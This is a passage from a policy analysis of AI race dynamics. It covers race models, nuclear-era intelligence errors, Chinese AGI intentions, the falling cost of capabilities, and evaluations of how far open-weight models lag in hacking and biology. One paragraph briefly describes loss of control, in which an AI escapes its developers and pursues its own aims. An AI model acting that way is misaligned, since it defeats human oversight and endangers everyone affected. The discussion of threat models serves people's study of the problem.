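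The outsider also needs a realistic chance of winning with what it has, which depends only partly on catch-up time. A program a year behind may be unable to match the joint project's best AI model but still be able to gain a decisive advantage with a rushed cyberweapon. A theft or a published breakthrough could suddenly make a program that had given up capable again, which would be dangerous if the program belonged to a hostile state. If the theft brought it fully level, the model predicts that it would become more careful again.

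Finally, analysts should ask who would suffer if the outsider's AI went wrong. In the simplified rule above, the follower loses 1 in a disaster. If it would lose only half as much, because others would bear most of the damage, rushing becomes worthwhile at half the enmity. For the follower that was close behind, the threshold drops from 0.25 to about 0.13.

Whether a disaster caused by the outside program would also harm the joint project affects whether the project has to respond. In an extension of Stafford and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The follower may still gamble, but the leader no longer has a reason to rush to stop it. An outsider that could mostly harm itself, for example by automating its own power grid too early, gives the project much less reason to hurry than one whose AI could escape its control and spread abroad.

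### Whether benefits would change the outsider's choice

An outsider that expects to share in the joint project's success has less to gain from a gamble. In the Subversion example, the follower paused only if a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a safe loser received 30% of what the winner gets, that threshold would fall to 2.2 times. But a winner may have little reason to keep sharing its gains.

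*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, examines a deal that avoids this problem. Two states do AI research, and either can cause accidents that harm both. The first to reach "transformative AI" gains a lasting advantage. Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The follower gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first.

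Paying a follower to stop racing can fail in cases where sharing technology with it would work. A follower that takes cash to stay out keeps falling behind until it no longer threatens anyone, and the leader then stops paying. The follower can see this coming, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough that its threat to resume racing remains credible. Cash does work in some versions of the model, particularly when discoveries are slow, because the leader then keeps paying for a long time.

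Forethought's proposed profit share looks more like cash and could fail in the same way unless something other than fear of the outsider kept the payments coming. The right to buy access to models has a similar weakness, because an outsider that only rents a model doesn't learn how to build one and can lose access at any time.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on the size of the gap. *The IAEA Solution* finds that a deal can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large when the prize for being first is large and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, which are the conditions that concern a joint project most. In one example, a deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind, because a follower one discovery behind would rather race and a leader three ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A joint project with a very long lead may therefore be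 the least willing to offer terms that an outsider could trust.

If the deal breaks down, an outsider that has received years' worth of technology will also be much closer to the frontier than one that has received only money. The joint project would have less time to respond, but its rival would have less reason to take risks. Better monitoring would make the deal safer, although Stafford and Trager find that some deals can hold even if the leader cannot see the follower's research. In those cases, the follower keeps to the deal because the race would be long or accidents would do serious harm.

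Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained help with civilian nuclear energy. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain. Evidence also suggests that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although those that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program.

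## Checking whether the pressure comes from misjudging the program

A joint project has to estimate how far behind an outside program is, how quickly it could catch up, and how much risk it would take, and the project may hurry because one of these estimates is wrong. The outside program may be close, it may be far behind while the project believes it is close, or the project may know too little to rule out that it is close.

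A useful test is whether the joint project would have as much reason to hurry if analysts could see everything inside the outside program. It would if the program really is close, but that reason would disappear if the program is far behind and the project has misjudged it.

Uncertainty is harder to classify, because nobody knows beforehand what accurate information would show. Suppose analysts think an outsider has a 20% chance of catching up in 4 months and an 80% chance of needing 14. The average is 12 months. The project wants 9 months, 6 for safety work and 3 to respond to a surprise, so it has enough time on average but not in one case out of five. Worrying about that one case isn't an error, even if the outsider later turns out to need 14 months. But accurate information would remove the pressure in the other four cases, so the project should usually try to get that information before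 it tries to speed up.

The worry becomes an error if the project treats the 20% chance as a certainty, or if nobody collects evidence that is easy to get and would settle the question. The project also needs to estimate how likely the threat is. Nobody can ever completely rule out a secret program that is about to overtake, so if the mere possibility were enough, it would justify hurrying forever.

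### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which already compared public capabilities with secret ones. A state's performance is still its capability x minus its chosen safety level s, but the better performer no longer wins every time. A state with performance k₁ beats a rival with performance k₂ with probability

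1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably better performance wins. When m is 0, the winner is random.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are level. Each wins half the time, so giving up a unit of safety costs it 1/2 on average. The same cut raises its chance of winning by m/4, and winning is better than losing by enmity × s. The two sides balance when

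safety = 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows what happens at maximum enmity.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.3 wins | Safety chosen by two states that know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 100% |
| 6 | 86% | 33% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 10% |

Making capabilities public therefore has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart can relax, while states that turn out to be close cut their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, a race is safer when both capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, as long as decisiveness is below about 6. Above that level, making capabilities public makes the race more dangerous.

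The effect can be large. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins, enmity is at its maximum, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to 1, and the average chance of disaster is 30%. If each state knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/2, up to 1, and the average chance is 15%. With secrecy, the danger comes from races in which both states are weak, which are rarer than races in which one is close behind the other. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, secrecy makes no difference.

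Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and in 1944 the Manhattan Project, its program to build one, cost 0.4% of the country's GDP. Frontier AI has probably become more decisive too, as developers have learned how dependably extra compute improves their models. If so, public proof that two programs are level could do real harm.

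Two historical examples in the same paper fit this pattern. The United States gave its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then put a satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how advanced its program was.

In the model, either both states can see each other or neither can. This leaves out the important case where one side sees the other without being seen, as intelligence agencies try to do. A joint project that secretly learned an outsider was far behind could relax without telling the outsider anything. So the result gives much more reason to be careful about announcing what analysts find than to avoid looking.

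### Late news and hidden models

Information can also arrive too late to be useful. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and no new risk arises once both have stopped. Eventually the danger grows so large that each firm would stop if the other did.

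If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger continues as well. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop still exist.

In one example, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster per unit of time, which can be read as a year. Racing forever is then self-sustaining only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. So if firms are sure their rival would respond to a stop, even very poor monitoring is evidently enough to keep the race from sustaining itself.

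Doubt about the rival's intentions does far more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 4.7%, no monitoring is fast enough, and they race to disaster. At about 8%, the result depends on the monitoring in an odd way:

- If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms may stop together or may race forever.
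- If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race forever.
- If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first pays, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

When the speed of news is in the middle range, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because the news will arrive fairly soon. But it still arrives too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make things worse, although a larger one makes them better.

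A mistaken belief about an outsider's aims can therefore keep a joint project racing, even if the analysts have measured the outsider's capability perfectly. If the project wrongly believes that fanatics run the outside program, it will never see any point in stopping.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse a related problem, caused by hidden models, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms try to advance only as fast as safety research does, but each sees the other's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can therefore develop at full speed for the whole delay without being detected. If safety research moves at half the full speed of development, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds.

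We can solve their condition for keeping such an arrangement together using invented numbers. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, both firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms still hold back |
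|---|---|
| Below 5% | None is short enough |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

When firms are less afraid of disaster, they need to see each other's work sooner, because the danger does less to restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies so that each side learns about the other's models before deployment.

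### The German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet test

Each of these models assumes that a leader responds sensibly once it learns the truth about its rival, but leaders in the nuclear age often didn't.

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. American officials knew too little over the next five years to rule it out, so their fear was reasonable. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research.

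In late November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was far from having one. In April 1945 the team reached a small experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

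The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost nobody followed. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered.

Emery-Xu and colleagues partly attribute the project's preference for speed over safety to uncertainty about Germany. Their example is the first bomb test, which went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but not the test on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the reason to hurry was the war with Japan, not a German bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he would have "done nothing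 for the bomb".

The Soviet Union was ahead in one respect when the missile gap began, having tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. That October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which he later admitted was a bluff. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40.

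Photographs from spy satellites did the most to correct the error. In September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. In October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was well ahead.

Yet the United States had just 40 ICBMs when it learned the truth, and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Since nearly all of the buildup came afterwards, the mistaken belief can be only part of the explanation, though they treat the buildup as its result. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on closing the gap, and production plans were already under way. Better information may still have limited the buildup, because the Air Force had wanted as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles and got 1,000. The mistaken belief helped to start a real race, in which the Soviet Union expanded its own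 force and passed the American total around the end of the decade.

The CIA made the opposite error with the Soviet atomic bomb, underestimating how close the program was to a test. In July 1949 it judged that the Soviet Union could test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated the same dates. President Truman announced the test three days later.

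The estimate was wrong by almost four years, and the true date fell outside the stated range. One reason was that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had secretly passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Analysts who considered only what Soviet scientists could do by themselves were bound to get the date wrong, so an estimate of catch-up time has to include diffusion.

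Learning the truth made the United States speed up. Truman expanded bomb production, and in January 1950 he ordered work to continue on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 2,400 in 1955. Some of this pressure was a rational response to a rival that really was closer than expected. But the surprise probably added to the pressure by giving officials reason to distrust other reassuring estimates.

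The leader did not slow down after learning the truth in any of these cases. Three famous cases prove little, and a race that good intelligence prevented would have left fewer traces for historians. Still, they suggest that a joint project should settle the facts before it commits money and reputations to going faster. It could also write down beforehand which findings would make it slow down, so that officials would have to explain any decision to ignore them.

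### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. On 27 January the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

Some of the alarm was justified. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson point out that R1 arrived only four months after the first version of o1. OpenAI had said little about its methods, but o1's release proved that this kind of reasoning worked, so competitors could pursue it knowing it was possible. A follower that needs only four months to reproduce a major advance is close behind. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws the further lesson that Chinese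 developers may find routes to AGI that need less compute.

Other parts of the reaction rested on mistakes. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million. Many people took that for the cost of DeepSeek's whole effort, but it left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. OpenAI's o1 was also no longer the frontier, since the company had announced results for its successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. And a lag of four months was within the range that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models since 2023, though at the short end.

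Investors soon changed their minds, and Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025. That same month, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". R1 can't be the only cause, because Trump had already rescinded safety reporting requirements for AI companies at the start of his term. But officials never withdrew the argument for hurrying when the more dramatic claims about R1 turned out to be wrong.

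Later surprises have come from underestimating Chinese developers. The Wire China describes the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in 2026 as another shock for people who thought Chinese companies weren't working at the frontier or had fallen far behind. An analyst who had played down R1 as hype would have been badly prepared for both.

### The dispute over what China's government wants

A program's aims matter as well as its position, because a capable developer with no interest in overtaking creates less pressure. For several years, many American specialists said that China's government was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that it neither thought human-level AI was near nor organised its policy around getting there.

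Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, took this view in testimony to a US House committee, saying that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. Planned spending also supports this view. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes Chinese officials as focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

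The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces AGI from a 2017 national plan that mentioned general AI theory, through a state-backed institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and competitions in several provinces, to the national AI+ plan of August 2025. On this reading, spreading AI through the economy and reaching AGI are parts of one strategy, so evidence that Beijing is spreading AI is not evidence against its pursuing AGI. CSET also lists the national government among those pursuing AGI.

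Much of the disagreement is about the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能. The Jamestown Foundation counts them as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. High Capacity, Chan's newsletter, describes the same measures as ordinary support for computing, data and applications, with no hint of a radical transformation of society.

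The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to dismiss as evidence of interest in AGI. It calls for exploring paths towards 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) and separately for developing general-purpose large models, so the two terms presumably mean different things. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Beijing is curious about AGI but not yet convinced. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention 通用人工智能, and most of the government's concrete targets are about deployment.

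Two questions that Qian recommends in another article, *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, help clarify the dispute: what does "AGI" mean, and who is "China"? Several Chinese companies plainly want human-level AI. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 that shows DeepSeek's founder committed to building it. Thompson also interviewed the economist Martin Chorzempa, who thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. The evidence about national leaders is weaker. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate in which the sceptic replies that being "all in on AI" isn't the same as racing towards AGI.

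Official language can lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate a program. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, so they describe their work differently from American companies that expect AI to speed up AI research. Yet Qian reports that a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organization used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, so an analyst searching speeches for that term would have missed both.

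By November 2026 the official language had changed too. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article about obstacles to global AI governance on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) discusses an earlier, similar warning in the journal. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but it didn't call for slowing down and may not reflect a change in policy. The warning is better evidence of what the government believes than of what it intends to do, because a government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously could decide either to hold back or to try to get there first.

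The Chinese government's view of AGI matters to a joint project mainly because it affects how quickly the lag could change. Chinese companies are a few months behind regardless of what their government thinks. But if the government decided to race, it could pool the country's chips, as in *AI 2027*, and catch up much sooner. A joint project may hurry unnecessarily if it assumes the race has already started, but it could repeat the mistake of 1949 if it assumes there will never be one.

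The government's willingness to stop is just as important. Thompson describes a common American argument that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. People who make it often admit they don't know much about China. In *Racing to Ruin*, an unfounded belief that the rival will never stop is enough to keep both sides racing. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026 that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, which is some evidence against that belief. China's own record of the meeting gives little detail, so this shows some willingness to talk but not yet to stop.

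### Who gains from a wrong estimate

Exaggerating a rival is useful to anyone who wants money or fewer rules. Arbel and Tokson list examples from the American debate. Senator Ted Cruz argued in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation. A technology lobbyist cited the race against China to oppose separate state laws, and advertisements cited it to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Kennedy and the Air Force had similar reasons to believe in the missile gap.

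The rival may exaggerate too. Khrushchev's boast made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, but it also provoked a buildup that the Soviets couldn't match for years. Chinese AI companies need investors, which may give them a reason to exaggerate. Qian notes that Z.ai's chief executive set out a path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public.

Some groups also benefit from understating a rival's progress. An outsider that fears sabotage or trade restrictions may prefer to look harmless, as South Africa did. People who want a leader to pause have a reason to think its lead is long. Officials who designed export controls want to show that the controls work, but they also need the rival to look threatening enough to justify keeping them. The managers of a joint project might report a comfortable lead because its members are paying for one.

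A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Fuchs's handlers and American hawks would both have said in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was coming soon, and they would have been right. The practical precaution is to have the estimate made by people whose budgets don't depend on the answer, and to scrutinize most closely the claims that suit whoever is making them.

A mistaken belief that a rival is close can also become true. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's defensive investment looks aggressive to the other, which responds in kind, and the response is then taken as more evidence of a race. They are campaigning against the idea of a race, and they may underrate how far companies would compete without it. But if a joint project speeds up because it wrongly believes an outsider is close, the outsider may speed up in reply. If it does, then after a year or two the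 outsider would be close, and accurate information would no longer remove the pressure.

### Evidence that narrows the uncertainty

Physical evidence settled the historical cases better than speeches or estimates of industrial capacity. Captured papers and a failed reactor showed how far Germany's program had gotten, and satellite photographs showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Radioactive debris proved that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but gave no warning before the test.

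Independent tests show fairly reliably what an outside program can do, even allowing for the ways benchmarks mislead, but only once the program has a model and chooses to release it. The results set a minimum for the program's capability. Analysts can roughly estimate the maximum speed of its own research by counting its chips and measuring the electricity its data centres use. Neither method accounts for a stolen model, so analysts also need to know whether anyone has broken into the joint project.

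Even imperfect evidence of this kind can be very useful. Suppose the project surveys the data centres of the outsider with a 20% chance of catching up in 4 months. The survey would find few chips in 90% of the cases where the outsider is 14 months from catching up, and in 30% of the cases where it is only 4 months away. Finding few chips would then lower the chance that it is close from 20% to about 8%, and finding many would raise it to about 64%. The survey is worth paying for because the project would probably make a different decision in each case. Another expert opinion on the meaning of 通用人工智能 would be unlikely to change the estimate as much.

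The minimum and maximum estimates differ because outsiders to the program don't know what unreleased models it has or how much of its research AI already does. Only people with inside access can see these directly. Spies and departing staff provide some of this information. Evaluators working inside the program would provide more, and sooner, but the program would have to let them in and would presumably want similar access to the joint project in return.

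That exchange is probably safest while the joint project has a long lead. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about decisive races, two programs that inspect each other and find they are far apart can both be more cautious, but two that find they are level may take less care over safety. A joint project that proposes inspections only once it is worried about an outsider may therefore be proposing them at the worst time.

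## Judging whether a program that stays behind can still become dangerous

The level at which a capability becomes dangerous does not change when the frontier advances. An outside program that follows the joint project at a constant distance will therefore cross every threshold the project crosses, some months or years later, and the lead only determines how long the project is the only one with the capability.

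### When a follower crosses a fixed threshold

Suppose that in January 2027 a joint project is 12 points short of a dangerous threshold and gains 2 points a month, so it crosses in July 2027. An outside program is 12 points behind the project, so it is 24 points short of the threshold.

| Outside program's progress | Crosses the threshold | Months after the project | Points behind the project by then |
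|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | January 2028 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.5 points a month | May 2028 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 point a month | January 2029 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 points in 2027, then half as many each year | Never | – | – |

The program that gains one point a month still crosses the threshold, on a date an analyst could work out in advance. Its deficit triples in two years, so someone who cares only about who is ahead could stop watching it. The program in the last row never crosses the threshold, because its yearly gains add up to no more than 20 points. It might represent a country that can't replace its chips or copy anyone else's methods.

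Even a program that never increases its spending can cross, because a given capability gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why, adapting an argument that Tucker and colleagues made in 2020 about training data. They write a model's performance p as

p = f(i),

where i is the money spent on compute for training, and f improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. The improvement has an access effect: a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. It also has a performance effect: a given sum of money buys more performance.

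The performance effect usually keeps the leader ahead. An advance that lets a small company build last year's best model also lets the biggest spender build something better. In Pilz and colleagues' illustration, a large developer reaches a new capability first, a medium-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large developer is far beyond it. Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost no room to improve and everyone else catches up.

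Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months. At these rates, the cost of reaching a given accuracy halves about every 6.5 months. Actual prices fit this fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every 6.3 months. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every 7.2 months.

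If the cost halves every h months, an outsider with budget B can afford a model that cost the leader C after

delay = h × log₂(C / B).

Suppose the joint project spends $1 billion on the model that crosses the threshold in July 2027. An outsider with $100 million could afford the same ability about 22 months later, in spring 2029, and one with $10 million could afford it in early 2031. If someone published a method that immediately cut the cost to a fifth, both dates would come 15 months earlier, and the $100 million program would cross the threshold in early 2028.

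These dates are rough. They could be later because leading developers now publish less about their methods, which slows the fall in everyone else's costs. They could be earlier if a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who can run the model crosses the threshold on the day they download it. Abilities can also appear abruptly as models improve, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous ability until many people have the model.

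### Dangers that better AI can offset

How much a late crossing matters depends on whether someone with better AI can cancel the danger.

Hacking is the danger a leader is best placed to defend against. A software flaw is useful to attackers only until defenders fix it, and a stronger model can find the same flaws before a weaker one does. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their lead in this way. The advantage is largest against individuals and smallest against well-funded states, whose models are closer to the frontier. Even if a ceiling on ability narrows the gap between models, a leader with more chips can still run many more copies of its own.

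Even with a good model, such a defence might have to work inside sensitive networks and make decisions without waiting for a person, which creates risks of its own. Companies also may not build it unless governments pay them to.

Biological weapons are a much worse case. As Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A better model also can't instantly manufacture a vaccine or persuade people to take it.

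Some biological tools don't need a large program. Training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 arithmetic steps, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. The training limit in Forethought's draft treaty is 10^27 steps, ten million times what AlphaFold took. A joint project could enforce that limit perfectly and still miss a specialised model like AlphaFold.

Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can't stop it, depends even less on who is ahead. The danger begins when the outsider's own AI is capable enough to escape control. A stronger AI elsewhere would help only if its owners could use it to contain the outsider's, and Pilz and colleagues note that an AI that is hard to control is also hard to use for defence.

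### What happened with hacking in 2026

Events in 2026 tested the hopeful view of cyber defence. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could secure their software first. The Decoder reported that about 50 companies had it at the start.

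How long this head start lasted depends on the test. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June, security researchers found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. But finding a bug is only one part of an attack, and broader tests showed a longer lag.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. On the short tasks, as in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. On a 32-step range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Both Opus models came out before Mythos Preview. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for the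 open-weight models of 2025, so the lag was shrinking.

Kimi K3 did not close the gap either. It scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American tests in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

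Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Moonshot model, then reached the level that Anthropic had restricted. Moonshot launched it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a June model in the same line as Mythos Preview. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot therefore published weights comparable to Mythos 5 about five months after that model and seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

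Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's results suggest that it kept much of its hacking ability. Attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot was selling the model partly on its coding ability.

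A model's size is a modest barrier to misuse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the class with about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent chips to run the model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity, which could catch some attackers as long as they need rented chips.

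Running costs are falling as well. In AISI's July tests, one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest of the four on that range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. That matters when the attacker has thousands of possible targets and needs to find only one that is careless.

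### Why attacks rose before open models caught up

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models.

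The rise began in September, two months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the attackers may have used resold access to stronger closed models, but those using open models had systems well below the level of Mythos. Attacks evidently became worthwhile below the threshold that developers and governments were watching.

The NCSC also said that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. So far, these attackers have only needed to be ahead of organisations that hadn't taken basic security measures, not the best defenders. A joint project's better model protects those organisations only if they use what it finds.

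Defenders used their head start to fix software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in October. As of early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered. This fits the idea that a leader can offset part of the danger. But systems remain vulnerable after a fix is published until their users install it.

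The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. However, the current attack software is easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two AI models had solved the hardest cyber range AISI had built, in which nobody had planted a flaw. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after that announcement, anyone could have the same ability between about April and July 2027.

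### Biological risk in open-weight models

AISI warns against applying the lag it found in cyber abilities to other abilities, so biology needs its own evidence. Closed models reached a worrying level of biological ability some time ago. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for Deep Research, a tool from early 2025, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as the AI policy researcher Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it treated the model as having high capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

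Open-weight models were further behind at that time. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, also in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in risky areas of biology. Even that version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April. It did only slightly better than other open-weight models, so the best of those were probably also behind o3.

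That reassurance is now out of date, because by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher overall than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. If ability in biology rises roughly with general ability, models that OpenAI would have guarded as a biological risk became downloadable around the first half of 2026. This is an inference from general scores, and a direct test could show that a particular model is weaker or stronger in biology than its score suggests.

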